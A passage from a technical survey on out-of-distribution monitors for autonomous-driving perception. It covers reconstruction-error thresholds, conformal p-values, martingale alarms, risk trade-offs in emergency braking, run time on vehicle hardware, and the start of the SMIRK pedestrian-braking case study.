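They fitted the curve to errors on the training images, which is a more practical concern because an autoencoder usually rebuilds images it has trained on slightly better than new ones. If errors on new ordinary images were 10% larger, the 5% threshold would give false alarms on about 11% of frames, and the 1% threshold on about 3%. Fitting the curve to a held-out calibration set avoids this bias.

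### False alarms per minute

A camera running at 10 frames a second takes 600 images a minute, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce six false alarms a minute on average. These alarms would come in bursts, because a stretch of road that the autoencoder reconstructs badly stays in view for a while. If a typical burst lasted 20 frames, the driver would experience one about every three minutes.

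To average one falsely flagged frame an hour, the false-alarm rate would have to be 1 in 36,000. On the fitted Gamma curve, that rate corresponds to a threshold of 0.092, but even among 100,000 ordinary images, only about three would exceed it and could be used to check it. A stricter threshold also reduces correct detections. Stocco and colleagues found that with the false-alarm rate set below 1%, their monitor raised almost no alarms, false or correct.

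False alarms and detection delay are more usefully measured in time than in frames. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) monitors the errors of a network that predicts where other road users will go, and tries to detect when those errors change. It measures false alarms by the average time until the first alarm when nothing has changed, and delay by the worst case over every possible time of change and every history of errors before it. It also models ordinary errors as switching between two distributions. Reconstruction errors on camera images probably behave similarly, since a tree-lined street is harder to reconstruct than an open motorway.

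### Smoothing the errors

The simplest way to use several frames is to average them. SelfOracle compares its threshold with the mean of the last k errors:

s_t = (e_t + e_(t−1) + … + e_(t−k+1)) / k

With k = 10 and ordinary errors of 0.038, a single frame with an error of 0.2 raises the average to 0.054, below the 1% threshold of 0.065. If the error jumps to 0.09 and stays there, the average crosses the threshold on the sixth frame. At 10 frames a second, smoothing therefore delays detection by about half a second.

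Averages vary less than single errors, so a threshold fitted to single errors should give fewer false alarms than intended once the errors are smoothed. In nominal driving, SelfOracle's VAE version raised false alarms in 4.6% of windows with the 5% threshold and in 0.2% with the 1% threshold. Stocco and colleagues counted windows of 30 frames and left out further false alarms that directly followed the first. Without smoothing, if each frame had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 26% of these windows would contain at least one. Stocco and colleagues take their figures as confirmation of the Gamma model, but the close match at 5% probably comes from several effects that happened to cancel out.

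In *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021) fit a regression to the most recent VAE errors and extend it a fixed number of steps into the future. They raise an alarm if the last few predicted errors all exceed a limit, which can give a warning before the actual error becomes large. Predictions further ahead are less certain, so they suggest requiring more of the predicted errors to exceed the limit.

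### Conformal p-values

Conformal anomaly detection does away with the fitted curve and counts calibration images instead. If S₁, …, Sₙ are the errors of n calibration images and S is the error of a new image, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration errors ≥ S) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few calibration images had an error as large as the new one.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose the new image is ordinary and the n + 1 images are *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new error is then as likely to be the largest as the second largest, and so on down to the smallest. Without ties, p takes each of the values 1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), …, 1 with equal probability, and ties can only make it larger. For any limit t between 0 and 1,

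P(p ≤ t) ≤ ⌊t(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ t

where ⌊·⌋ rounds down to a whole number. An alarm at p ≤ 0.01 therefore has at most a 1% chance of going off on an ordinary image.

With 2,040 calibration images, this rule raises an alarm when the new error exceeds the twentieth largest calibration error, so for a single frame it is another fixed threshold. Unlike a fitted curve, it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but p can never fall below 1/2,041, so the rule cannot provide the very low false-alarm rates that such a curve appears to offer. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*) include a smooth density estimate in their software for users who want smaller p-values, but warn that the guarantee no longer holds with it.

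The scoring rule must stay fixed after training, and the calibration images must not be used in training. The guarantee that the p-values are valid doesn't depend on how well the autoencoder separates familiar from unfamiliar images, but an autoencoder that can't separate them will miss nearly all the unfamiliar ones.

The 1% limit is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, but a car uses only one. With 2,040 independent calibration images, the true rate for a given set will usually lie between 0.6% and 1.5%. With 99 images, it has a 14% chance of exceeding 2%. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a correction that makes the p-values valid for the actual calibration set with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The correction raises the p-values, so the monitor detects fewer unfamiliar images.

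Exchangeability is the hardest condition to satisfy on the road. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but frames from one drive are not independent. Shuffling the calibration images does not help when the new frame comes from another drive.

If only the mix of ordinary conditions has changed, weighting the calibration images can help. Suppose night images make up 10% of the calibration set but 30% of current driving. Each night image should then get a weight of 3 and each day image a weight of 7/9. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that the weights must be accurate, and that no weighting can make up for conditions absent from the calibration set. For camera images, the weights would have to be estimated, which is a difficult learning problem.

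### Cai and Koutsoukos's alarm rule

Cai and Koutsoukos thought an alarm based on a single p-value would be too sensitive, so they combined several p-values for each frame and then accumulated the result over time.

Sampling N codes for the frame gives N reconstruction errors, and comparing these with the calibration errors gives N p-values, p₁ to p_N.

The next step combines the p-values into one number, using the *power martingale*:

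M = Π ε · p_k^(ε−1)

The product runs over the N p-values, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. M can be understood as the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the p-values will be small. Each p-value multiplies the capital by ε · p^(ε−1). If p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is

∫₀¹ ε · p^(ε−1) dp = 1

so the bet is fair and the gambler can expect no profit. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value is a *martingale*. Large capital is evidence that the p-values are smaller than they should be.

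With ε = 0.5, the multiplier is 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Ten p-values of 0.01 give 5¹⁰, about 9.8 million, while ten of 0.5 give 0.03. To avoid choosing ε, Cai and Koutsoukos average M over all values of ε from 0 to 1, which gives about 184 million for the ten p-values of 0.01 and 0.2 for the ten of 0.5.

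The last step is a *cumulative-sum test*, which adds up the evidence from frame to frame:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln M_t − δ)

The monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold τ and then resets S to zero. Subtracting δ at every frame stops small fluctuations from adding up. In one of their settings, N = 10, δ = 6 and τ = 156. If the logarithm is natural, a frame with ten p-values of 0.01 adds 19 − 6 = 13, so the alarm comes on the twelfth such frame in a row, after 0.6 seconds at 20 frames a second. A frame with ten p-values of 0.5 lowers S by about 7.6, but not below zero.

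### Deep SVDD

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested a monitor based on deep support vector data description (deep SVDD), which has no decoder. It trains a network φ to map ordinary images as close as possible to a fixed point c, and scores a new image x by its squared distance from that point, ‖φ(x) − c‖². This training objective is designed for anomaly detection, whereas an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input.

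A network could satisfy this objective by mapping every image to c. To prevent that, the designers leave out the constant (bias) terms in its layers, avoid activation functions with an upper and lower limit, and set c to the network's average output before the main training begins. Cai and Koutsoukos took the starting weights from an ordinary convolutional autoencoder.

Deep SVDD gives one score per image and cannot produce several versions of the image. The monitor therefore calculates M from the p-values of the last N frames and raises an alarm when ln M exceeds τ, without using a cumulative sum.

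### The braking experiment

The main test used the 200 simulated braking runs already described. Cai and Koutsoukos trained both monitors on the distance estimator's images and collected another 2,040 images for calibration from simulations with the same random settings. In each run, the precipitation setting started between 0 and 10, then rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points a frame, starting after 10 to 30 frames and stopping between frames 90 and 110. The monitors were supposed to raise an alarm in the 92 runs where precipitation passed 20.

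| Monitor | N | δ | τ | False alarms (108 runs) | Average delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 5 | 42 | 2 | 17.91 |
| VAE | 5 | 5 | 49 | 0 | 19.84 |
| VAE | 10 | 6 | 156 | 0 | 18.65 |
| VAE | 10 | 10 | 106 | 0 | 19.30 |
| VAE | 20 | 16 | 250 | 2 | 17.63 |
| VAE | 20 | 18 | 240 | 0 | 18.46 |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | – | 8 | 2 | 15.12 |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | – | 9 | 1 | 20.85 |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | – | 12 | 1 | 14.38 |
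| Deep SVDD | 10 | – | 14 | 0 | 17.78 |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | – | 16 | 1 | 12.02 |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | – | 17 | 0 | 13.29 |

Neither the VAE monitor nor deep SVDD missed any of the 92 runs at any setting. The VAE monitor's average delay was about 0.9 seconds, during which a car at the starting speed travels about 25 m. Part of this delay comes from the gradual increase in rain. Eighteen frames after passing 20, the rain level has risen by only 2 to 9 points, and rain at 22 looks much like rain at 20. Deep SVDD was faster at most settings, and with N = 20 and no false alarms it needed about five fewer frames than the VAE.

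Deep SVDD also reacted less than the VAE monitor to the harmless speed-limit sign. Cai and Koutsoukos attribute this to Deep SVDD's window of several frames.

These are good results for a small test. The run Cai and Koutsoukos illustrate lasted seven seconds, and if that is typical, the 108 normal runs add up to less than 13 minutes of driving. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could be as high as about one every four minutes, at 95% confidence. They also searched for values of δ and τ that kept the average delay below 25 frames, apparently using the same 200 runs, so new runs would probably give slightly worse results.

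Speed limits the choice of N. On a desktop computer with a graphics card, the VAE monitor took 19 ms per frame for N = 5, 37 ms for N = 10 and 75 ms for N = 20. A new frame arrives every 50 ms, so the monitor with N = 20 could not keep up. A newer computer in 2022 still needed 65 ms. The time grows in proportion to N, which suggests that the decoder rebuilt the images one after another. Processing them together might be faster. Deep SVDD took about 2 ms regardless of N.

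Cai and Koutsoukos later tried the method on the Ford recordings, with a monitored network that estimated changes in the car's heading. The training drive was on motorways and bridges under cloud, and the unfamiliar drive was on residential streets in sunshine. In 100 episodes of 20 seconds, half from each kind of driving, six settings of the VAE monitor together produced no false alarms and one missed detection. The average delay was between 1.5 and 2 seconds. Because the weather and surroundings both changed, the two drives were fairly easy to tell apart, and the test does not show which change the monitor detected.

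### Ten reconstructions of one frame

The N p-values for a frame are not independent. All N reconstructions come from the same frame, and most of the error comes from what the bottleneck loses, which hardly changes from one random code to the next. If one p-value is small, the others will be small too. The martingale requires the p-values for an ordinary frame to be independent and uniformly distributed, and Cai and Koutsoukos incorrectly stated in 2020 that they are.

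In the extreme case, all ten p-values are identical. About 1% of ordinary frames have a p-value of 0.01 or less, and with ε = 0.5 each of these frames gives an M of at least 9.8 million. If the ten p-values were independent, the probability of such a value would be at most one in 9.8 million. Counting one piece of evidence ten times raises the probability of this false signal to almost 100,000 times that limit.

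Increasing N makes this worse. For a frame whose p-values are all 0.01, the logarithm of the averaged martingale is 9 with N = 5, 19 with N = 10 and 39 with N = 20, even though the camera has supplied no new information. Cai and Koutsoukos had to raise δ and τ to compensate. Drawing several codes averages out some of the randomness in the reconstruction, but in the braking test 20 codes were hardly better than five.

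Cai and Koutsoukos withdrew the claim in their 2022 article. They accept that the p-values are neither independent nor uniform, but argue that the method still works because ordinary images give large p-values. Most ordinary images do, but a valid p-value must be small for some of them. The article also reports that without the final step, the cumulative sum, the martingale values of familiar and unfamiliar frames overlapped by about 32%, so any threshold on M alone would have given many errors. Some of this overlap comes from frames just beyond the rain boundary, which look almost ordinary. The low number of false alarms in the braking test is therefore an empirical result of tuning δ and τ, not a consequence of the conformal guarantee.

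Their p-value formula causes a smaller problem. It has no "plus one" in the numerator or denominator:

p = (number of calibration errors ≥ S) / n

If the new error is larger than every calibration error, p is zero and M is infinite, so a working program has to replace p with some small positive number. The standard formula includes a "plus one" that keeps p at or above 1/2,041 for this calibration set. With that formula and N = 10, δ = 6 and τ = 156, the alarm would need at least five frames, however strange the image. Omitting the "plus one" also breaks the exact guarantee, though the difference is tiny with 2,040 calibration images.

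Deep SVDD avoids using one frame repeatedly, but the p-values in its window are also dependent, because successive frames 50 ms apart are nearly identical. In 2022 Cai and Koutsoukos chose the window length by measuring how strongly the scores were correlated over time. The average correlation fell below 0.1 for time scales longer than nine frames, and they used a window of ten.

### Results from another research group

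In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) tested the VAE monitor on different simulated drives and got much worse results. They used 20 clear-weather CARLA drives for training and 13 for calibration, and added fog, snow or darkness to 27 others with image-editing software. The VAE monitor had an AUROC of 0.52 in fog, 0.53 in snow and 0.51 at night, which is close to guessing. Their own detector scored between 0.97 and nearly 1.

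Researchers may tune a competing method less carefully than their own, which could exaggerate the gap. The ordinary images in the braking test were also all similar, because every run showed a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Complete drives contain much more variety, which may have hidden the effect of the weather on the reconstruction error.

Kaur and colleagues also simulated a camera that freezes and keeps sending the same picture. A monitor that examines frames one by one performs poorly here, because each frame looks normal. Their detector changes the order or speed of the frames in a 16-frame window, for example by reversing or shuffling them. A network trained on ordinary driving then predicts which change was made. A large error indicates that the sequence does not behave like ordinary driving. In a frozen sequence, reversed and unreversed frames look the same, so the network cannot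 tell whether they were reversed.

The group takes only one calibration window from each drive so that the windows are independent. This is a sound way to handle similar frames, but it makes the p-values coarse. With 13 calibration drives, the smallest possible p-value is 1/14, or about 0.07. An alarm at p ≤ 0.01 would require at least 99 drives, which a carmaker could easily collect but few researchers have. In a test on real videos of skidding cars, 14 calibration windows gave a false-alarm rate far below the target. The group then used all of the roughly 862 overlapping windows from 34 drives. The average false-alarm rate came close to the target, although these windows were no longer independent.

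The detector draws several random changes for each window and combines the resulting p-values by Fisher's method. If t is the product of n p-values, the combined p-value is

t · Σ (−ln t)^i / i!

with the sum running from i = 0 to n − 1. Two p-values of 0.1 have a product of 0.01, so they combine to 0.01 × (1 + 4.6) = 0.056. The formula is correct for independent p-values. If the second merely repeats the first, the correct answer remains 0.1.

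Kaur and colleagues' proof of their false-alarm guarantee treats the p-values as independent because the changes are drawn independently. But every change is applied to the same window, so a window that is unusual but still familiar could produce large errors for all of them. The proof therefore seems to have the same gap as Cai and Koutsoukos's 2020 argument. When Kaur and colleagues combined five p-values, the measured false-alarm rate stayed close to the target.

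Cai and Koutsoukos also acknowledge that, even for a single p-value, the guarantee covers only one new window. Extending it to a whole sequence would require a fresh calibration set for every window, and with one fixed set the average false-alarm rate may exceed the target. The VAE monitor's average rate was always well below the target, but this result is hard to interpret because the method's alarms depend on δ and τ, not on a direct limit for the p-values.

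### Martingales over a whole drive

A martingale can also run through an entire drive, with one p-value for each frame. By *Ville's inequality*, a fair martingale starting at 1 has a probability of at most 1/λ of ever reaching λ. An alarm threshold of 100 would therefore limit the chance of a false alarm to 1% for the whole drive, however long it lasts, which is much more useful than a limit of 1% per frame.

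It holds only if each p-value is valid given all the earlier ones. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a version with randomised p-values that are independent and uniform as long as the distribution does not shift. P-values computed from a fixed calibration set do not have this property. If the set contains unusually easy images, all later p-values tend to be too small and the error accumulates. For this reason, Hennhöfer and colleagues present their own curves from a fixed set only as illustrations.

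The similarity between successive frames is a more serious problem. If a car spends two seconds on a street that is slightly hard to reconstruct, it may produce forty frames with p-values of 0.05. With ε = 0.5, these multiply the martingale by 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, even though the street is ordinary. Using one frame every few seconds would reduce the dependence between frames, but it would make the monitor too slow for emergency braking.

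A long period of normal driving creates the opposite problem. When the p-values are uniform and ε = 0.5, the logarithm of the martingale falls by 0.19 per frame on average. After a minute at 20 frames a second, it is about 232 below its starting point. If the scene then becomes unfamiliar and every p-value drops to 0.01, the martingale takes around 147 frames, more than seven seconds, to reach 100. The software of Hennhöfer and colleagues includes a version of the martingale that keeps restarting. This version reacts faster to late changes and still satisfies Ville's bound when the p-values are valid. The cumulative sum of Cai and Koutsoukos avoids the problem because it never falls below zero, but Ville's bound does not apply to it.

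*WATCH* (2025) combines martingales with the weighted p-values described above. Such methods are meant to monitor systems after deployment, where a slow response may be acceptable. They seem better suited to detecting over hours or days that a fleet of cars has moved into conditions its calibration set does not represent. Hennhöfer and colleagues likewise mention retraining and recalibration as possible responses to a martingale alarm.

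### Guarantees about missed detections

Conformal p-values limit false alarms on ordinary images but not missed detections, because limiting those would require knowing how unfamiliar images are distributed. Prashant and Easwaran (2022), in *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, try to limit missed detections for VAE monitors. They sample the latent distribution, count how often the samples violate a conformal constraint, and derive a bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the detection error for unfamiliar images. They checked the bound with data from CARLA. Because the bound comes from sampling, it covers only the kinds of image that the samples represent and may not hold for objects nobody had thought of.

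Five of the seven researchers behind *CODiT*, along with four colleagues, have since proposed monitoring safety directly instead of unfamiliarity. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), they argue that an unfamiliar input need not lead to a violation of a safety requirement.

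## Deciding what an alarm triggers and fitting the monitor into the time budget

A monitor improves safety only if its alarm triggers a helpful response and the car has enough time to carry it out. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar systems, advises engineers to specify a required response and a deadline for every condition they monitor.

### Possible responses

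Braking is the simplest response because it doesn't require identifying what is unfamiliar in the image. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) tested it with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. Their monitor, which uses autoencoders and related networks, raised an alarm at a person lying in the car's path, and the car made an emergency stop. The training data had included pedestrians, but none lying down. After the team retrained the system on the recorded images, the monitor no longer raised an alarm in the same scene, so the ordinary driving software had to stop the car for the person. The test was a demonstration, and the paper gives no error rates for it.

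*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that braking hard on a motorway can itself cause a crash, and that handing control to the driver is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction. If a driver needs three seconds to take over, a car at 100 km/h travels 83 m in that time.

Slowing down is a milder response, and Pomerleau's test vehicle used it in the 1990s. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 50 to 35 km/h roughly halves it. A false alarm then delays the trip by a few seconds instead of causing an emergency stop.

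An alarm can also trigger a switch to a different sensor or controller. In the *Simplex architecture*, a monitor switches from a complex controller to a simple, verifiable one when it detects that the complex one is unsafe. Ferreira and colleagues consider this hard to apply to cameras, because few simple controllers can perform vision-based tasks without machine learning.

LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, offers a partial solution. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a LiDAR method that is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This bound also gives a maximum safe speed. An earlier version could respond only with a full stop, which made the car overcautious. In the new version, the safety layer sends the driving software the constraint its plan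 violates and requests another plan. It overrides the software only if the second plan fails too.

Aslam and colleagues also want their alarm to switch the car to a LiDAR system with fixed geometric rules, but they have not yet validated the switch. The fault that set off the alarm may affect the backup too. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared sensing, model or timing failures can disable several safeguards at once. Heavy rain, for example, can degrade both LiDAR and camera images.

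Some recent systems plan a more specific response. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes driving software that looks for a recovery path, follows it if it passes a check, and brakes only if no path passes. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, prepare the response before any alarm. Large vision-language models can take several seconds to suggest a safe place to stop, so the robot queries one during normal operation and stores the coordinates of the places it suggests. When a monitor raises an alarm, a fast planner only has to find a route to one of these places. They tested the method mainly on drones and a walking robot, but mention empty road shoulders as possible stopping places for cars.

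Responding more cautiously does not always improve driving. *Centaur* (2025) reports tests of fallback layers, which replace a driving network's planned path with a conservative one when the network is uncertain. The fallback lowered the overall driving score whichever uncertainty measure triggered it, and the score fell further when the measure caught more of the network's failures. The score partly rewards progress, so a safe but slow path loses points. A more sensitive reconstruction-error monitor might also make the car drive worse if the response is crude.

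### Triggering or blocking emergency braking

In an AEB system, an alarm can either trigger the brakes or stop the recogniser from triggering them. Switching from one to the other swaps the consequences of false alarms and missed alarms. In the table, the monitor should raise an alarm when the recogniser is wrong about whether there is an obstacle.

| Monitor's mistake | Alarm triggers braking | Alarm blocks braking |
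|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Needless braking on a clear road | Missed obstacle, because the car ignores a correct detection |
| Missed detection | Missed obstacle, because neither network reports it | Needless braking for an obstacle that does not exist |

Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed obstacles if alarms trigger braking, but increases them if alarms block it. In the pedestrian-braking system SMIRK, an alarm blocks braking, for reasons covered in the next section. An AUROC calculated without considering what an alarm triggers cannot show whether false alarms or missed alarms are more dangerous.

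*Safe Perception* (2022) notes that a monitor with many false alarms can cause frequent, unwanted braking. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three separate measures: *safety gain*, the improvement in safety that the monitor brings; *availability cost*, the loss of performance; and *residual hazard*, the danger that remains. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies safety gain and availability cost to a driving monitor.

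### Risk in a system with two ways to brake

Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, combine both kinds of mistake in a single number. Their car brakes if either an object detector reports an obstacle or a monitor raises an alarm. They define risk as the sum, over all hazardous events, of each event's probability times its severity:

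R = Σ P(Eᵢ) · S(Eᵢ)

The system has two such events, a missed hazard and needless braking. Yuhas and Easwaran rate the severity of a missed hazard as 3, because it can lead to a head-on collision, and needless braking as 1, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind.

They find the probabilities with a *fault tree*, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that can cause it:

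missed hazard = (monitor silent or late) AND (object detector misses the obstacle, or is late while an obstacle is present)

needless braking = no obstacle AND (object detector reports one OR monitor raises an alarm)

The system misses a hazard only when neither network produces a positive output in time, but a positive output from either one is enough to cause needless braking. The monitor can contribute to either failure even when it correctly classifies the image as familiar or unusual.

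With a few symbols, the effect of the monitor is easy to calculate. Let h be the share of images with an obstacle, m the share in which the object detector misses one, f the share in which it reports one that isn't there, and a the share in which the monitor raises an alarm. If no answer is late and the monitor's alarms are independent of the object detector's mistakes, as Yuhas and Easwaran assume, the probabilities are

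P(missed hazard) = m(1 − a)

P(needless braking) = f + a(1 − h − f)

With severities of 3 and 1, the total risk is

R = (1 − a)(3m + f) + a(1 − h)

Here 3m + f is the risk without a monitor, and 1 − h is the risk of braking at every image. The monitor moves the risk from 3m + f towards 1 − h in proportion to how often it raises an alarm.

### The co-design experiment

Yuhas and Easwaran recorded 100 clips of 500 images each in a simulated CARLA town and added artificial rain at ten levels, from 0 to 90%. Their object detector was YOLOv7-tiny, a small network that draws boxes around vehicles and pedestrians. Its performance began to fall at about 10% rain, so they counted images with more than 10% as OOD. The monitor was either a reconstruction-based VAE or a β-VAE scored on its latent code.

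Both networks ran on a Jetson Nano, a small computer with 2 GB of memory and a graphics processor that could run only one of them at a time. The monitor always ran first, because the object detector would otherwise have occupied the processor for nearly the whole period. If a network missed its deadline, the system discarded its output.

The designers had to share the available time between the two networks. Larger input images improve accuracy but take longer to process, so an automated search varied the type of monitor, both input sizes and both thresholds together. It rejected any design that used the processor more, on average, than the best system without a monitor.

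| Design | Images per second | Object detector input | Monitor input | Processor use | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector only | 4 | 192 × 192 | – | 92.5% | 0.6337 |
| With β-VAE monitor | 3 | 384 × 384 | 16 × 16 | 66.5% | 0.2735 |
| With β-VAE monitor | 4 | 160 × 160 | 64 × 64 | 92.3% | 0.2104 |
| With monitor | 5 | no feasible design | – | – | – |

At 4 Hz, the monitor reduced the calculated risk from 0.6337 to 0.2104 with almost the same processor use. Yuhas and Easwaran call this a 42.3% reduction, but that figure matches the absolute difference, 0.4233, and the relative reduction is about 67%. To make room for the monitor, the search cut the number of pixels in the object detector's input by about 31%.

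The search found no feasible design at 5 Hz on this computer. Even at 4 Hz, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 3.5 m between images.

The result at 3 Hz shows roughly how noisy these numbers are. A design that meets a 250 ms deadline should also meet one of 333 ms, so the lowest risk at 3 Hz should be about as low as at 4 Hz. It was 30% higher, probably because training and the search both involve chance.

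The reconstruction-based monitor had a higher risk than the β-VAE in every experiment because it also has to run a decoder, which often made it miss its deadline. Full reconstruction was therefore too slow for this computer, but the comparison doesn't show that it was worse at recognising rain. A faster processor or a smaller decoder could change the ranking.

The calculation also exaggerates the benefit of the monitor. For the system without a monitor, it counts every late answer from the object detector as a missed hazard, even on an empty road, but for the combined system it counts late answers only when an obstacle is present. The size of the exaggeration depends on how often the object detector was late.

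### How the share of rainy images drives the result

Eight of the ten rain levels counted as OOD, so 40,000 of the 50,000 images, or 80%, were OOD. The share in the test set may have been higher, because Yuhas and Easwaran used 8,000 of the 10,000 in-distribution images to train and validate the object detector. They do not state which images they used for the final test. If they tested on the other 2,000 and all 40,000 OOD images, about 95% of the test images were OOD.

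A monitor that works well on such a set raises an alarm for most images, so the car brakes most of the time. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the experiment counts an obstacle as present whenever the image contains a vehicle or pedestrian, even one outside the car's path. Most images in a busy simulated town probably contain one.

The risk formula makes the combined risk a weighted average of the risk without a monitor and the risk of braking at every image. The combined risk was 0.2104, and the lowest risk found without a monitor was 0.6337. Ignoring late answers, the risk of braking at every image must therefore have been below 0.2104, so by this measure constant braking would have done better than the optimised system. The article doesn't report the share of images with an obstacle, but the formula implies that it was at least 79%.

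Ordinary driving would give very different results. If the monitor raised an alarm on 2% of images and everything else stayed the same, the risk would move only 2% of the way towards that of constant braking, from 0.634 to about 0.625. If a real AEB system needs to brake in only a tiny fraction of images, constant braking has a risk close to 1, and the same alarms would raise the risk slightly, to 0.641.

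Suppose the monitor raised an alarm at exactly those images in which the object detector could not detect anything. If a share h of these images contained an obstacle, not braking would carry a risk of 3h and braking a risk of 1 − h. Even with alarms perfectly matched to the detector's weaknesses, braking would therefore be better only if more than a quarter of the images contained an obstacle.

That threshold depends on how much worse a missed obstacle is than a needless stop. A ratio of 3 to 1 means one missed obstacle is as bad as three needless stops. If a missed obstacle were 100 times as bad as a needless stop, braking would be justified with obstacles in only 1% of the images. Engineers would need to derive this ratio from the speeds and traffic in which the system will operate. A gentler response than emergency braking would make each false alarm less harmful.

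### Independence assumptions on a real road

Yuhas and Easwaran assume that, when both networks finish on time, the monitor's outputs are independent of the object detector's. Their justification is that the networks are trained separately. But both networks receive the same image, and the monitor is useful because its alarms should be more common when the object detector is wrong. If the outputs were strictly independent, a monitor that raised the same number of alarms at random would have the same calculated risk.

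In heavy rain, the dependence probably helps, because the object detector misses more obstacles but the monitor also raises more alarms. The true probability of a missed hazard would then be lower than the calculated one. The dependence is harmful for a small, dark figure at the edge of an otherwise ordinary street. The object detector may miss the figure, and the monitor may raise no alarm because so few pixels are unusual.

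They also assume that results are independent from one image to the next, but acknowledge that this does not hold in a practical system. If a system missed an obstacle in 20% of images and each miss were independent, it would miss the obstacle in four images in a row only 0.16% of the time. But rain or glare that hides a pedestrian in one image is usually still there a quarter of a second later, which makes four misses in a row much more likely. Results are also linked because braking changes what the camera records next.

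Deadline misses are also related, because both networks wait for the same processor. Yuhas and Easwaran account for this dependence within a single image but not across successive images. They warn that the calculated risk is valid only if the test data contain the same mix of rare situations the car will meet. At least 80% of the images show heavy rain, so the data do not meet this condition for ordinary traffic.

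### Running the monitor on vehicle hardware

In Cai and Koutsoukos's tests, the monitor took about as long to run as the network it checked, so adding a monitor roughly doubles the computing load if both run on one processor.

Engineers can make the monitor faster by compressing it. In *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024) store weights with fewer bits, remove whole layers and retrain the network, and then set the least important weights to zero. On a Jetson Nano, these methods cut the run time of a β-VAE monitor by 38% and lowered AUROC by 1%. For an optical-flow monitor, run time fell by 20% on the graphics processor and 28% on the main processor, with AUROC within 5% of its original value. Feng and colleagues had earlier made a version of their optical-flow monitor more than four times faster by using 8-bit integers,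 with comparable detection performance.

Compressing the VAE often raised its training loss without making detection much worse. Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran explain that a higher loss does little harm if it rises equally for familiar and unfamiliar images. Their monitors score the latent code, so this result may not hold for reconstruction error. They needed some unfamiliar images to decide how far to compress, as with the choice of code size.

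More powerful hardware can run larger monitors. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) adapted a monitor that uses features from a large pretrained vision model to compare small patches of an image with examples from its training data. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a much more powerful computer than the Nano, the original version handled about four images a second. Scoring on the main processor took most of the time. Moving this step to the graphics processor raised the speed to 16 images a second, and compiling the whole program for the hardware raised it to 75, or about 13 ms per image.

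This speed is well above their target of 25 images a second, but they measured it on images 640 pixels wide. They measured accuracy on a road data set of small obstacles at 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. The monitor's average precision, which summarises how many flagged pixels are correct across all thresholds, was 87% within the road area. It fell to 0.2% across the whole image because the monitor flagged many harmless things beside the road. An AEB system that braked for any flagged pixel would be unusable, so it would need a reliable way to restrict the alarm to the car's path.

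The 13 ms is an average over 2,000 runs and leaves out the time to load and prepare the image. Meeting a deadline depends on the slowest runs, which can take much longer when several networks share a processor. *DARIS* (2025) describes a scheduler that runs several networks on one graphics processor and gives some of them higher priority. It is meant for *soft* real-time tasks, in which an occasional late answer is acceptable. For emergency braking, the car also needs a safe response when an answer is late.

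Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, treat lateness as a reason to switch controllers. They divide a single chip into two isolated parts. The neural networks run in one part under an ordinary operating system, while a safety monitor and a simple backup controller run in the other under a system with predictable timing. If the neural controller gives a dangerous command or misses its deadline, the backup takes over. In Yuhas and Easwaran's design, by contrast, a late answer triggers nothing. Nesti and colleagues tested their design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover. The rover's monitor checks limits such as speed and distance from obstacles, and they leave out-of-distribution detection to future work.

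## A complete case: pedestrian emergency braking in the SMIRK system

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that a group of Swedish research institutes and companies built for a driving simulator. They published its code, its images and a complete safety case for its machine-learning component. The safety case, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, follows SOTIF and AMLAS and gives enough detail to trace how each design decision affected the test results, including which pedestrians the monitor stopped the car from braking for.

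The engineers kept the ODD small so they could cover it fully. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight and without other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed.

### From radar signal to braking

SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their speed and direction. It continues only if the result is below 4 seconds.
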